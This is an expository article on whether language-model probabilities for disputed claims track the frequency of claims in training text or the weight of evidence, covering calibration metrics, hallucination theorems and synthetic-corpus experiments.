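# Calibration of language-model probabilities when training sources conflict

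## What a model's probability for a disputed claim measures

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles to predict how documents continue. These documents contradict one another, and some of their writers are much better informed than others. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses Covid vaccines as an example. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes the vaccines as safe according to most studies, while the conspiracy site InfoWars warns of contaminants that can trigger cancer. A model trained on both will give some probability to each account when a user asks about the vaccines.

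A model's probability for a disputed claim could equal the share of training texts, in that context, that assert the claim, which is called frequency matching. Or it could follow the weight of the evidence, meaning how strongly all the evidence favours the claim after allowing for the sources' reliability (how often their checkable claims are true) and their independence from one another. Joshi and colleagues use the term "classic view" for the idea that a model repeats the most frequent statement, true or not. They also point to experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's internal state whether a statement was true, which is hard to square with that view.

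Users want to read a probability of 0.8 as "right about eight times in ten". They can do so if the model is calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the claims to which it gives probability p are true, but training has a different objective.

### From next-token training to corpus frequencies

Models work with tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the corpus as the training documents joined end to end. At every position, the model uses the preceding tokens, called the context, to give each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token in it.

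For each prediction, the training procedure computes a loss of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training changes the model's parameters step by step to lower the average loss, called the cross-entropy loss. A base model is one that has had only this training.

Now take a single context that occurs many times. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) uses the words "The United", which a corpus continues in several ways. Let f(t) be the share of occurrences in which token t follows, and q(t) the model's probability for t. The average loss in this context is

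L(q) = −Σ f(t) log q(t).

Subtract from it the loss of a model whose probabilities are the frequencies themselves:

L(q) − L(f) = Σ f(t) log [f(t) / q(t)].

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q lies from f and is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, the negative of the divergence, Σ f(t) log [q(t) / f(t)], is at most Σ q(t) − Σ f(t), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The divergence is zero only when q = f. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the conditional frequencies of its corpus, which *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states as a proposition.

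Suppose that a hundred texts share an opening about a food additive, and that 80 of them continue with "safe" and 20 with "harmful". A model that gives "safe" a probability of 0.80 and "harmful" the remaining 0.20 has an average loss of 0.50, using natural logarithms. If it gives "safe" 0.50 instead, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.93. The loss depends on how often each word follows the opening, not on whether the additive is safe. If a toxicologist weighed the studies behind those same texts, put the chance of safety at 0.0017, and used that figure as the next-token probability of "safe", the average loss would be about 5.1.

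This describes the best possible model, and real ones fall short of it. *A Mathematical Exploration* lists imperfect optimisation, limited data and limited expressive power as reasons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that matching the distribution of the text exactly would require a prohibitively large corpus. Most long contexts occur only once, so there is no frequency to match, and the model has to pool similar contexts. The derivation doesn't specify which similarities count. Real models can also favour popular claims by more than their frequency in the text. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, argue from theory that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can magnify small differences in frequency, though they analyse systems that recommend products and videos. Frequency matching is best treated as a baseline for comparison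 with a real model's behaviour.

### A sum over kinds of source

The frequency in question is always a frequency in a context, and much of what a context does is narrow down who is writing. One can write this out:

P(claim | context) = Σ over s of P(s | context) × P(claim | s, context).

Here s ranges over kinds of source, such as health agencies, conspiracy sites or anonymous posts. P(s | context) is the probability that a text beginning with this context comes from a source of kind s. P(claim | s, context) is the probability that such a source, after this context, goes on to assert the claim. The equation is always true of a corpus because it is a rule of probability, but whether trained models compute anything like it is an empirical question. Joshi and colleagues hypothesise that they do, by inferring from context which cluster of writers, or "persona", a text belongs to and continuing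 accordingly.

By Bayes' rule, P(s | context) is proportional to how common source type s is, multiplied by how likely that type is to produce the context. If 80% of the texts on a question are posts that all assert a claim, and 20% are reviews that all deny it, the claim's probability after a neutral opening is 0.80. If the opening instead includes a phrase that is thirty times as common in reviews as in posts, the weights become 0.8 × 1 for posts and 0.2 × 30 for reviews, and the claim's probability drops to 0.8 / 6.8, or about 0.12. The phrase makes a review more likely to be the source but adds no evidence about whether the claim is true.

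Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use an equation of the same form, with a document's hidden "concepts" in place of kinds of source. They show that as a prompt supplies more examples of one concept, the weight on every other concept shrinks exponentially if the concepts are distinct enough. Their proof assumes an idealised corpus and a model that fits it exactly, so it shows that the mechanism is coherent but does not establish how much large models trained on web text rely on it.

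More direct evidence shows that a hint about the source can change a model's answers. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then put domains they chose before test questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with the domain of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. They sampled 1,000 questions per test and trained each model once, so the one-point drop may well be noise, though the six-point gain is less likely to be. The probability a model gives to a claim is therefore well defined only for a specified context.

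### Text probability, stated confidence and justified credence

The probability a model assigns to a text depends on its wording. A model may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds up the probabilities of all strings that express the same answer. The total is the probability that the model produces the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true.

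Comparing whole claims by their text probability brings in further disturbances, since rare words and awkward phrasing lower the probability of true and false sentences alike. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, start from Bayes' rule in its log-odds form:

log-odds that a claim is true = log [P(text | true claims) / P(text | false claims)] + prior log-odds.

The relevant measure is how much likelier a text is among true claims than among false ones, which does not depend on the text's overall probability. Srey and colleagues estimate this ratio by scoring the same sentence twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones, so that effects of wording common to both scores cancel. On English statements, this contrast ranked a true statement above a false one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for perplexity, a per-token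 measure of how improbable the text is, and 50% for chance. The average gap between confidence and hit rate was 0.16 for the contrast and 0.48 for perplexity, but this comparison somewhat favors the contrast because perplexity is not a probability and the researchers first had to rescale it to between 0 and 1. The contrast could also easily give a high score to a falsehood that circulates mostly in texts with a factual tone, which limits its use for disputed claims.

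Stated confidence is the certainty that the model writes out, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates these words like any other output, and they can differ from both the text probability and the hit rate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to answer grade-school mathematics problems and state its confidence. When the prompt included no supporting explanations, the model's stated confidence averaged 74%, but only 7.8% of its answers were correct. Kim and colleagues also measured confidence from token probabilities and from repeated sampling, and treated the three measurements separately.

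The credence that the evidence justifies is not a property of the model. Under the usual Bayesian norms, which Kim and colleagues set out, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability and disconfirms it if it lowers that probability, and evidence is stronger the more it raises the probability. Working out the justified credence requires knowing how reliable the sources are and which of them copied from others, and a count of assertions doesn't include that information.

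### Calibration to the text and calibration to the truth

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. At a minimum, the forecaster's average probability of rain should match the share of days on which it rained. Dawid's stricter condition is that, for every value t, it rains on a share t of the days with forecast t. This condition applies to a collection of forecasts, so a single claim with a probability of 0.8 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

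A language model's probabilities can be calibrated to the text or to the truth of the claim. They are calibrated to the text if, for example, continuations given probability 0.8 follow in 80% of such places in the corpus. Next-token training pushes towards this kind of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument why. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all strings the model rates above some threshold by a factor s, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has the same size as the gap between the model's total probability for those strings and their total probability in the corpus. If there is a gap, a small change in s lowers the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement.

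Nakkiran and colleagues extend this reasoning to the meaning of answers. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its top answer a 70% probability, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and a base model should leave few such "easy wins". They prove the link between calibration and the absence of easy wins, and assume, with partial theoretical support, that training achieves this absence. They state that calibration depends on the distribution of questions and reference answers used to measure it. That choice matters for disputed claims, but hardly matters for a question like the capital of France, where the texts and the answer key agree.

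If 80% of the relevant texts assert each of a hundred disputed claims, a model that matches frequencies gives each claim a probability of 0.80 and is perfectly calibrated to the text. It is also calibrated to the truth if 80 of the claims are true, but it is overconfident by 50 percentage points if only 30 are. The training loss is the same in both cases because it does not measure whether the claims are true. Frequency matching therefore produces calibration to the truth only when the share of texts asserting such claims matches the share of the claims that are true.

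### Eighty posts and twenty reviews

A numerical example shows how far a claim's popularity can diverge from the evidence for it. Suppose eighty posts assert a claim X, and such posts are right 55% of the time. Twenty reviews deny X, and such reviews are right 90% of the time. The probability of X before reading any of these sources is 50%. Assume also that each source is equally likely to be right whether X is true or false, and that the truth of X does not affect who writes about it.

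A frequency-matching model gives X 0.80, as 80 of the 100 texts assert it.

Weighing the evidence means starting from odds of one to one and multiplying by a factor for each source. A post that asserts X multiplies the odds on X by 0.55 / 0.45, about 1.22. A review that denies X multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.90, or one ninth, so one review offsets about eleven posts. If all the sources err independently, the posts together multiply the odds on X by about 9.4 million, and the reviews divide them by 9²⁰, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The probability of X is then about 8 in 10 trillion.

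Copying changes this result. If all eighty posts repeat one original, they contribute the factor of 1.22 only once. If the twenty reviews also rest on three independent studies, they contribute a factor of 9³ = 729 against X, and the probability of X is about 0.0017. If instead the posts are independent and every review copies a single study, the odds are 9.4 million divided by 9, or roughly a million to one in favour of X.

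| Relation between the sources | Probability of X on the evidence | Frequency matching |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 err independently | about 8 in 10 trillion | 0.80 |
| Posts copy one source; reviews rest on three studies | about 0.0017 | 0.80 |
| Posts are independent; reviews copy one study | about 0.999999 | 0.80 |

If the posts are independent, the probability of X falls from 0.66 to 0.18 when the reviews are based on eight independent studies instead of seven, so X goes from probably true to probably false.

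No sensible reader would hold a credence of 8 in 10 trillion, because the sources may not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that the posts all copy one source and, separately, a 1% chance that the reviews all copy one study, the probability of X is about 0.009. This is mostly because the posts are unanimous. Eighty independent sources that are each right 55% of the time would all agree less than once in 10²⁰ cases, so their agreement is overwhelming evidence that they copied. A reader who notices this discounts the eighty posts almost entirely, which is impossible from a count of texts alone.

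### How evidence could still enter

None of this proves that language models ignore evidence. Evidence could affect their probabilities in several ways, but each has a weakness.

People often repeat well-supported claims more than poorly supported ones. Textbooks, encyclopedias and news reports all give the accepted date of a battle, so a model that matches the frequencies in its training data is as accurate about the date as they are. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models rarely make mistakes about facts as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday. They also note that base models may replicate errors in their training data, and a model that matches frequencies learns a popular error the same way it learns a well-supported claim.

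Reliable sources may help a model to predict other text. An accurate account of an illness constrains what case reports, drug labels and later news stories will contain, while a false one mostly helps to predict repetitions of itself. A model that represents the accurate account could therefore lower its loss on many texts. The evidence so far supports only part of this. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models shown each document's web address during training predicted text better from the start, and needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test scores that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality brought no noticeable speed-up. Knowing who wrote a text evidently helps to predict it, but no one has yet shown that a model gains by tracking how good the writer is. Even if it does, the loss still favours asserting X wherever the context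 points to a writer who asserts X.

Truths that follow a rule can be easier to learn than irregular errors. One rule covers all correct additions, whereas random mistakes have to be memorised one at a time, so a model with limited capacity or training may learn the rule first. This idea motivated Krestnikov's (2026) experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, but he notes that his measurements have not confirmed it as the mechanism. The idea does not obviously apply to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, and a false doctrine with consistent rules may be just as easy to learn as the truth.

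Finally, developers train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. According to Kalai and colleagues, this post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe it as eliciting and refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can simulate. In the sum over sources, this moves most of the weight P(s | context) onto a single careful speaker. What this speaker asserts about a disputed claim still comes mainly from the same contradictory corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues also find that post-training on preferences or rewards often damages calibration, so an assistant can answer more accurately than its base model while its probabilities become a worse guide to when it is right.

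## What calibration tests on question sets show and miss

Researchers test whether a model's probabilities are calibrated to the truth by giving it questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. This test catches a model that gives answers a probability of 0.9 when only 60% of them are right. It is much less useful for telling whether a model weighs its sources or merely counts them, because either method can produce a perfect result.

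### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. If answers with an average confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, their point lies below the diagonal and the model is overconfident in that range.

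The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With N answers in total and n(b) of them in bin b, it is

ECE = Σ over b of [n(b) / N] × |hit rate in b − average confidence in b|.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the plain average of the ten gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency.

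The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the claims in a test are true, and a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to every true claim and 0.9 to every false one. With a single bin, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each of the two probabilities, the ECE is 0.9.

### Dividing the Brier score

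The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the model's probability that a claim is true and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing true claims from false ones, and it can be split algebraically into separate terms for this ability and for calibration.

Group the claims by the probability they received. In group k, the model gave probability p(k), and a share o(k) of the claims turned out true. The average squared gap in the group is

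o(k) × [1 − p(k)]² + [1 − o(k)] × p(k)² = [p(k) − o(k)]² + o(k) × [1 − o(k)].

Now average over the groups, with w(k) for the share of all claims that fall in group k and o for the share of all claims that are true. The leftover term o(k) × [1 − o(k)] averages to o(1 − o) minus the spread of the group hit rates around o. This gives

Brier score = Σ w(k) [p(k) − o(k)]² − Σ w(k) [o(k) − o]² + o(1 − o),

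or, in words, calibration error minus resolution plus base-rate uncertainty. Calibration error is the squared counterpart of the ECE. Resolution measures how far the model's groups differ from one another in their actual hit rates, and it lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the mix of true and false claims in the test.

Comparing Brier scores from different tests can be misleading, because the scores depend partly on how often the model is right. If a model solves only 2% of a set of programming problems, it can get a Brier score of about 0.02 by giving each solution a 2% chance of being correct. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect when they asked models to judge their own programs. The scores did not improve with model size, because the small models' programs were almost always wrong and therefore trivial to rate.

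### Two calibrated models with different knowledge

A hypothetical set contains 1,000 disputed claims, 700 of them true. For each claim, 70% of the sources support it. Model F gives every claim a probability of 0.70, as frequency matching would. Model E gives 0.95 to 600 of the claims, 570 of them true, and 0.325 to the other 400, 130 of them true.

| | Model F | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
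| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.094 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.116 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. F's reliability diagram has one point on the diagonal, and E's has two. E's lower Brier score comes entirely from resolution, which is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.70)², or about 0.094. F gives every claim a probability of 0.70, so it wouldn't help someone decide which claims to rely on. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point with a weather forecaster who is trivially calibrated because they give the annual average chance of rain every day.

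A good reliability curve or Brier score cannot show whether a model counts sources or weighs their evidence. Model E must be using something other than the overall share of supporting sources, since that share is the same for every claim, but it might be using the topic or style of the texts rather than the strength of the evidence. In most real question sets the share varies, so a model that only counts sources can still achieve some resolution. Suppose 500 claims have 90% support and are true 90% of the time, while another 500 have 50% support and are true half the time. A model that matches its probabilities to these shares has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a model that always gives 0.70. To tell counting from weighing, researchers have to hold the share of supporting texts fixed while varying the quality of the evidence, or choose claims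 where most texts support one answer and the stronger evidence supports the other.

The AUROC, another common metric, does not measure calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. F scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and E about 0.86. A model can have a high AUROC and still give poor probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When trained only on trivia and tested on arithmetic, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.93 but a Brier score of 0.19. After training on arithmetic and other tasks too, its AUROC rose only to 0.99, while its Brier score fell to 0.04. Most of the earlier penalty was probably miscalibration, since the ranking was already good.

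### Evidence that base models are calibrated

Much of the early evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the largest models' probabilities were close to how often their answers were correct. Calibration usually improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt included worked examples.

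Calibration depended a good deal on question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely and its calibration got much worse. Probabilities over a list of options are also relative to that list, so they leave out any probability the model would give to other wrong answers. Pairwise comparisons of true and false statements have the same flaw. The researchers also asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, using each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong option. The largest model was again well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This is encouraging, but a random wrong option is usually easier to recognize as false than a falsehood that many people believe.

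Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on questions without answer options. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They counted the model's response as correct if that group matched the reference answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a single word or a full sentence.

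Their explanation is that training leaves few easy ways to lower the loss. But a model can correct overconfidence about "Paris" only if it can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give some version of that answer. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France but much less so for a long calculation. To test this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics, models that could learn this prediction easily also tended to be well calibrated. Base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On the grade-school problems, they were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples.

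Among the base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a model that got few answers right could be as well calibrated as one that got many right. Kadavath and colleagues had also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks.

For disputed claims, the most important feature of the add-on test is that it uses no answer key. It compares a model's prediction of its own answers with those answers, yet it is used to forecast how well the model will match the truth. This can work if, as the theory assumes, the questions and reference answers resemble the training text, because calibration to the text then carries over to the answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, because it violates this assumption.

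Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA in their largest models. This result is compatible with the theory because the theory allows for miscalibration there without requiring it, and because the models saw all the answer options before choosing. Any worked examples in the prompts also came from the test itself. A few examples in which the popular answer is wrong could be enough to indicate that popular answers may be wrong on the other questions too.

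### What the hallucination theorems assume about the corpus

The best-known theoretical result in this area concerns invented facts. Kalai and Vempala study statements whose truth no general rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They call a false statement of this kind a hallucination if the model generates it, and they ask how often a calibrated model must do so. The answer depends on the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by n, the number of training documents. In their simplest version, with at least 99% probability,

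hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Suppose a million documents each state one fact, and 200,000 of these facts appear in only one document. If possible falsehoods outnumber facts by many orders of magnitude, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements. A model with a miscalibration of 0.10 could hallucinate in as few as 9.3%.

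An old statistical estimate uses the share of facts seen exactly once in the training data to approximate the chance that the next document will state a fact the data lacked. A calibrated model must assign roughly this much probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

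Calibration here means calibration to the text, so no answer key is involved. Kalai and Vempala make four main assumptions:

- each document contains at most one such statement;
- false statements greatly outnumber true ones;
- no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others;
- the training data contain only facts.

They add that removing the last assumption would require more notation but would not change the results. That may well be right for a lower bound on invention, but such a bound doesn't give the probability of a falsehood that the corpus repeats a thousand times.

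Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state this limit more explicitly. They write that the framework has no "semantic" notion of truth, because a fact is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. If a model learns from Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and a hallucination is a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. "The additive is safe" and "the additive is harmful" are both facts if the corpus includes both, so a model cannot hallucinate by asserting either one. Das and Srivastava also prove that hallucination in this framework nearly coincides with a simpler property they call innovation, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that more data alone cannot eliminate a model's hallucinations while it innovates. This result does not cover disputed claims either, because the training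 data already contain them.

Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They consider a classifier that must separate valid statements from errors, using examples that are half valid texts from the corpus and half errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as this classifier by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. The model's generation error rate is then at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid statements to errors. If no pattern in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the model will inevitably misclassify some birthdays and therefore invent some.

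These theorems still assume error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a real corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths" and say one may expect even higher error rates as a result. They describe the copying of such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and don't analyze it formally, because they consider the statistical parallel with classification self-evident. But for disputed claims, the question is how much probability a model gives to a particular error. Their classifier would not help answer it, because the errors it is given are random ones that rarely appear in the corpus. A popular falsehood has a high probability in the corpus and would pass the classifier's threshold as valid.

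Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows hallucination to stay below the monofact rate because it subtracts miscalibration from that rate, and miscalibration also rose.

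Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower monofact rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately worsening calibration. In one run with T5-small, at a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell by roughly 40% and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%.

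These results support the qualitative link between rare facts, calibration and invention, though Miao and Kearns deliberately did not try to verify the inequality itself. All their training statements were true, so no two sources disagreed. The repetition experiment may still be relevant to disputed claims, because Miao and Kearns explain its effect as a shift of probability towards the repeated statements, and that explanation does not depend on the statements being true. They warn that a model might become too inclined to generate whatever its trainers repeat.

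### Subgroups whose errors cancel

Model F is calibrated over the 1,000 claims as a whole, but not within the two groups that E separates. F is underconfident by 25 percentage points on the 600 claims that are true 95% of the time, and overconfident by 37.5 points on the 400 that are true 32.5% of the time. The two errors cancel when weighted by group size. If a tester instead averaged the absolute gaps of the two groups with the same weights, F's calibration error would be 0.30 rather than zero.

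Pooling results from different tests can hide miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on a harder, mostly competition-level set. A single calibration diagram for both sets could look much better than a diagram for either one, because the opposite errors would partly cancel.

Splitting results by topic or difficulty is easy and will reveal some of the cases where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. For disputed claims, the informative split is between cases where the better evidence supports the majority of texts and cases where it supports the minority. If the evidence is a good guide to the truth, a model whose probabilities match how often each position appears in the texts would be underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second. But this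 split requires someone to assess the evidence for each claim, and standard question sets don't include those assessments.

### Disputed questions and borrowed answer keys

Every measure so far needs an outcome of 1 or 0 for each claim, so testers tend to leave out questions that experts disagree on or that no one has settled. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two assistants, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. They dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, as disputed. Leaving out such questions is reasonable when the aim is to measure accuracy, but it means that calibration tests mostly use questions on which the sources already agree.

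Even the remaining questions can have faulty answer keys. TriviaQA lists ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and an assistant that gave the correct number, eight, was marked wrong. In other cases, automatic matching rejected a correct answer because of its wording. After Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%. Mistakes in the key bias calibration results toward apparent overconfidence, because some correct answers given with high confidence are counted as errors.

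Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers that the key had marked wrong, so their audit could raise a model's score but not lower it. If the key and the model repeat the same popular error, the test counts a confident wrong answer as correct, and this kind of audit misses it. This matters most when the key comes from the same kind of source as the training data. In a second experiment, Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet judge 100 biographical claims against the subjects' English Wikipedia articles. They overturned 15 of its 20 "contradicted" verdicts but did not check the "supported" ones. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so an error there could affect both the claim and the verdict on it.

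An answer key based on what most sources say can reverse the ranking of models F and E. Suppose the testers don't know which of the 1,000 claims are true and accept whatever most sources assert. Since 70% of the sources support each claim, the key marks all 1,000 as true. F's Brier score then drops from 0.210 to 0.090, while E's rises from 0.116 to 0.184. F now has the better score even though it cannot tell any two claims apart, and E loses mainly because of the 400 claims where it departed from the majority.

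Kadavath and colleagues explicitly describe correctness as accepted truth "according to humans". This standard works for a question like who was the first US president, but it doesn't specify which humans count when many people are wrong about a claim.

### Errors shared across samples

Without an answer key, one can ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign that they are right. Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers to each question and measured how many matched the original. All three matched in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The shared errors included a wrong attribution about a boxer and a wrong origin for an early ambulance.

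Agreement also predicted correctness less well than the confidence each assistant stated with its answer. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence. All these figures are rough because there were only 99 questions and few errors, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. Unanimous errors don't prove miscalibration, either. If nearly all of DeepSeek's 90 correct answers were also unanimous, about 96% of its unanimous answers would still have been correct.

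Repeated samples are not independent evidence, because they all come from one probability distribution, which the model learned from one corpus. If a model gives a popular error a probability of 0.95, three extra samples will all repeat it about 86% of the time. Drawing fifty samples instead of three gives a better estimate of the 0.95 but no new evidence about the claim, just as the eighty posts that copied a single original added no evidence. The confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measure is also a form of agreement between samples. It is well calibrated on trivia and mathematics because the most common answer's share of the samples roughly matches how often that answer is right. There is no reason to expect such a match for popular misconceptions.

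Asking the model directly for a probability avoids the extra samples, but the wording of the request becomes another source of variation. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability of being wrong instead of right. The reported probability moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8. A calibration result therefore applies to a model together with a particular way of asking, and a shift of this size could hide a modest effect of the evidence or be mistaken for one.

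## Correct and incorrect mathematics in equal amounts

Krestnikov generated the training corpus himself, so he could fix the share of training texts behind each answer. In his main experiments, half of the solutions to a set of mathematics problems are correct and half are wrong, so frequency matching would give the correct answers a probability of 0.5. He varies whether the wrong answers are unrelated mistakes or all follow from one false rule.

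### The corpus and the models

A program generated arithmetic, factoring, equation and differentiation problems with step-by-step solutions, and algebra software checked them. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. To create a random error, the program put a plausible miscalculation in a step, so the solution might end in 2x + 11. To create a coherent error, it applied the same false rule to every problem of that type. If the rule were that a(b + c) equals ab + c, this solution would end in 2x + 5.

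The main corpora contain 5,000 problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In a second design, each problem appears only once, with one or the other. Krestnikov trained transformers of 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on these texts, usually four times per condition with different random seeds, and later trained models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Apart from a few runs on ordinary prose, the models were trained on no other text, so they could not use arithmetic learned elsewhere. All the solutions share one format, so a preference for formal writing, for instance, cannot explain the results.

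The paper has gone through several versions. The latest keeps much of the earlier data, but its interpretation is quite different because the first measure turned out to be misleading.

### Why winning every pair proves little

The earlier versions relied on pair accuracy, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution to a problem than to a single incorrect one. This is a fair comparison, with a chance level of 50%, if only one wrong answer is possible.

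Suppose instead that ten wrong answers are possible and equally common. A frequency-matching model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. Pair accuracy is then 100%, because splitting the probability of error ten ways makes the correct answer ten times as likely as any single wrong one. The model is still exactly as likely to produce a wrong answer as the right one.

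Krestnikov's remedy is the aggregate share:

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over every possible error].

He can compute the sum because his program makes the errors and can list every one it might have made for a given problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. This is the null value, the share expected from frequency matching alone, in all the half-and-half corpora, however many different errors there are.

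A share above 50% shows that the correct answer gets more probability than its frequency warrants. A share below 50% is harder to interpret, since a model that can't do the arithmetic will also put probability on wrong answers. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained some models on a corpus without any false rule, where the share should be 100%. The share, measured against a family of 18 possible answers, was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure is therefore biased downwards, severely so for the smallest models.

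### Random errors lose some probability

With random errors, the two measures give very different pictures of the same models.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, each problem shown both ways | Aggregate share, each problem shown both ways | Aggregate share, each problem shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
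| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

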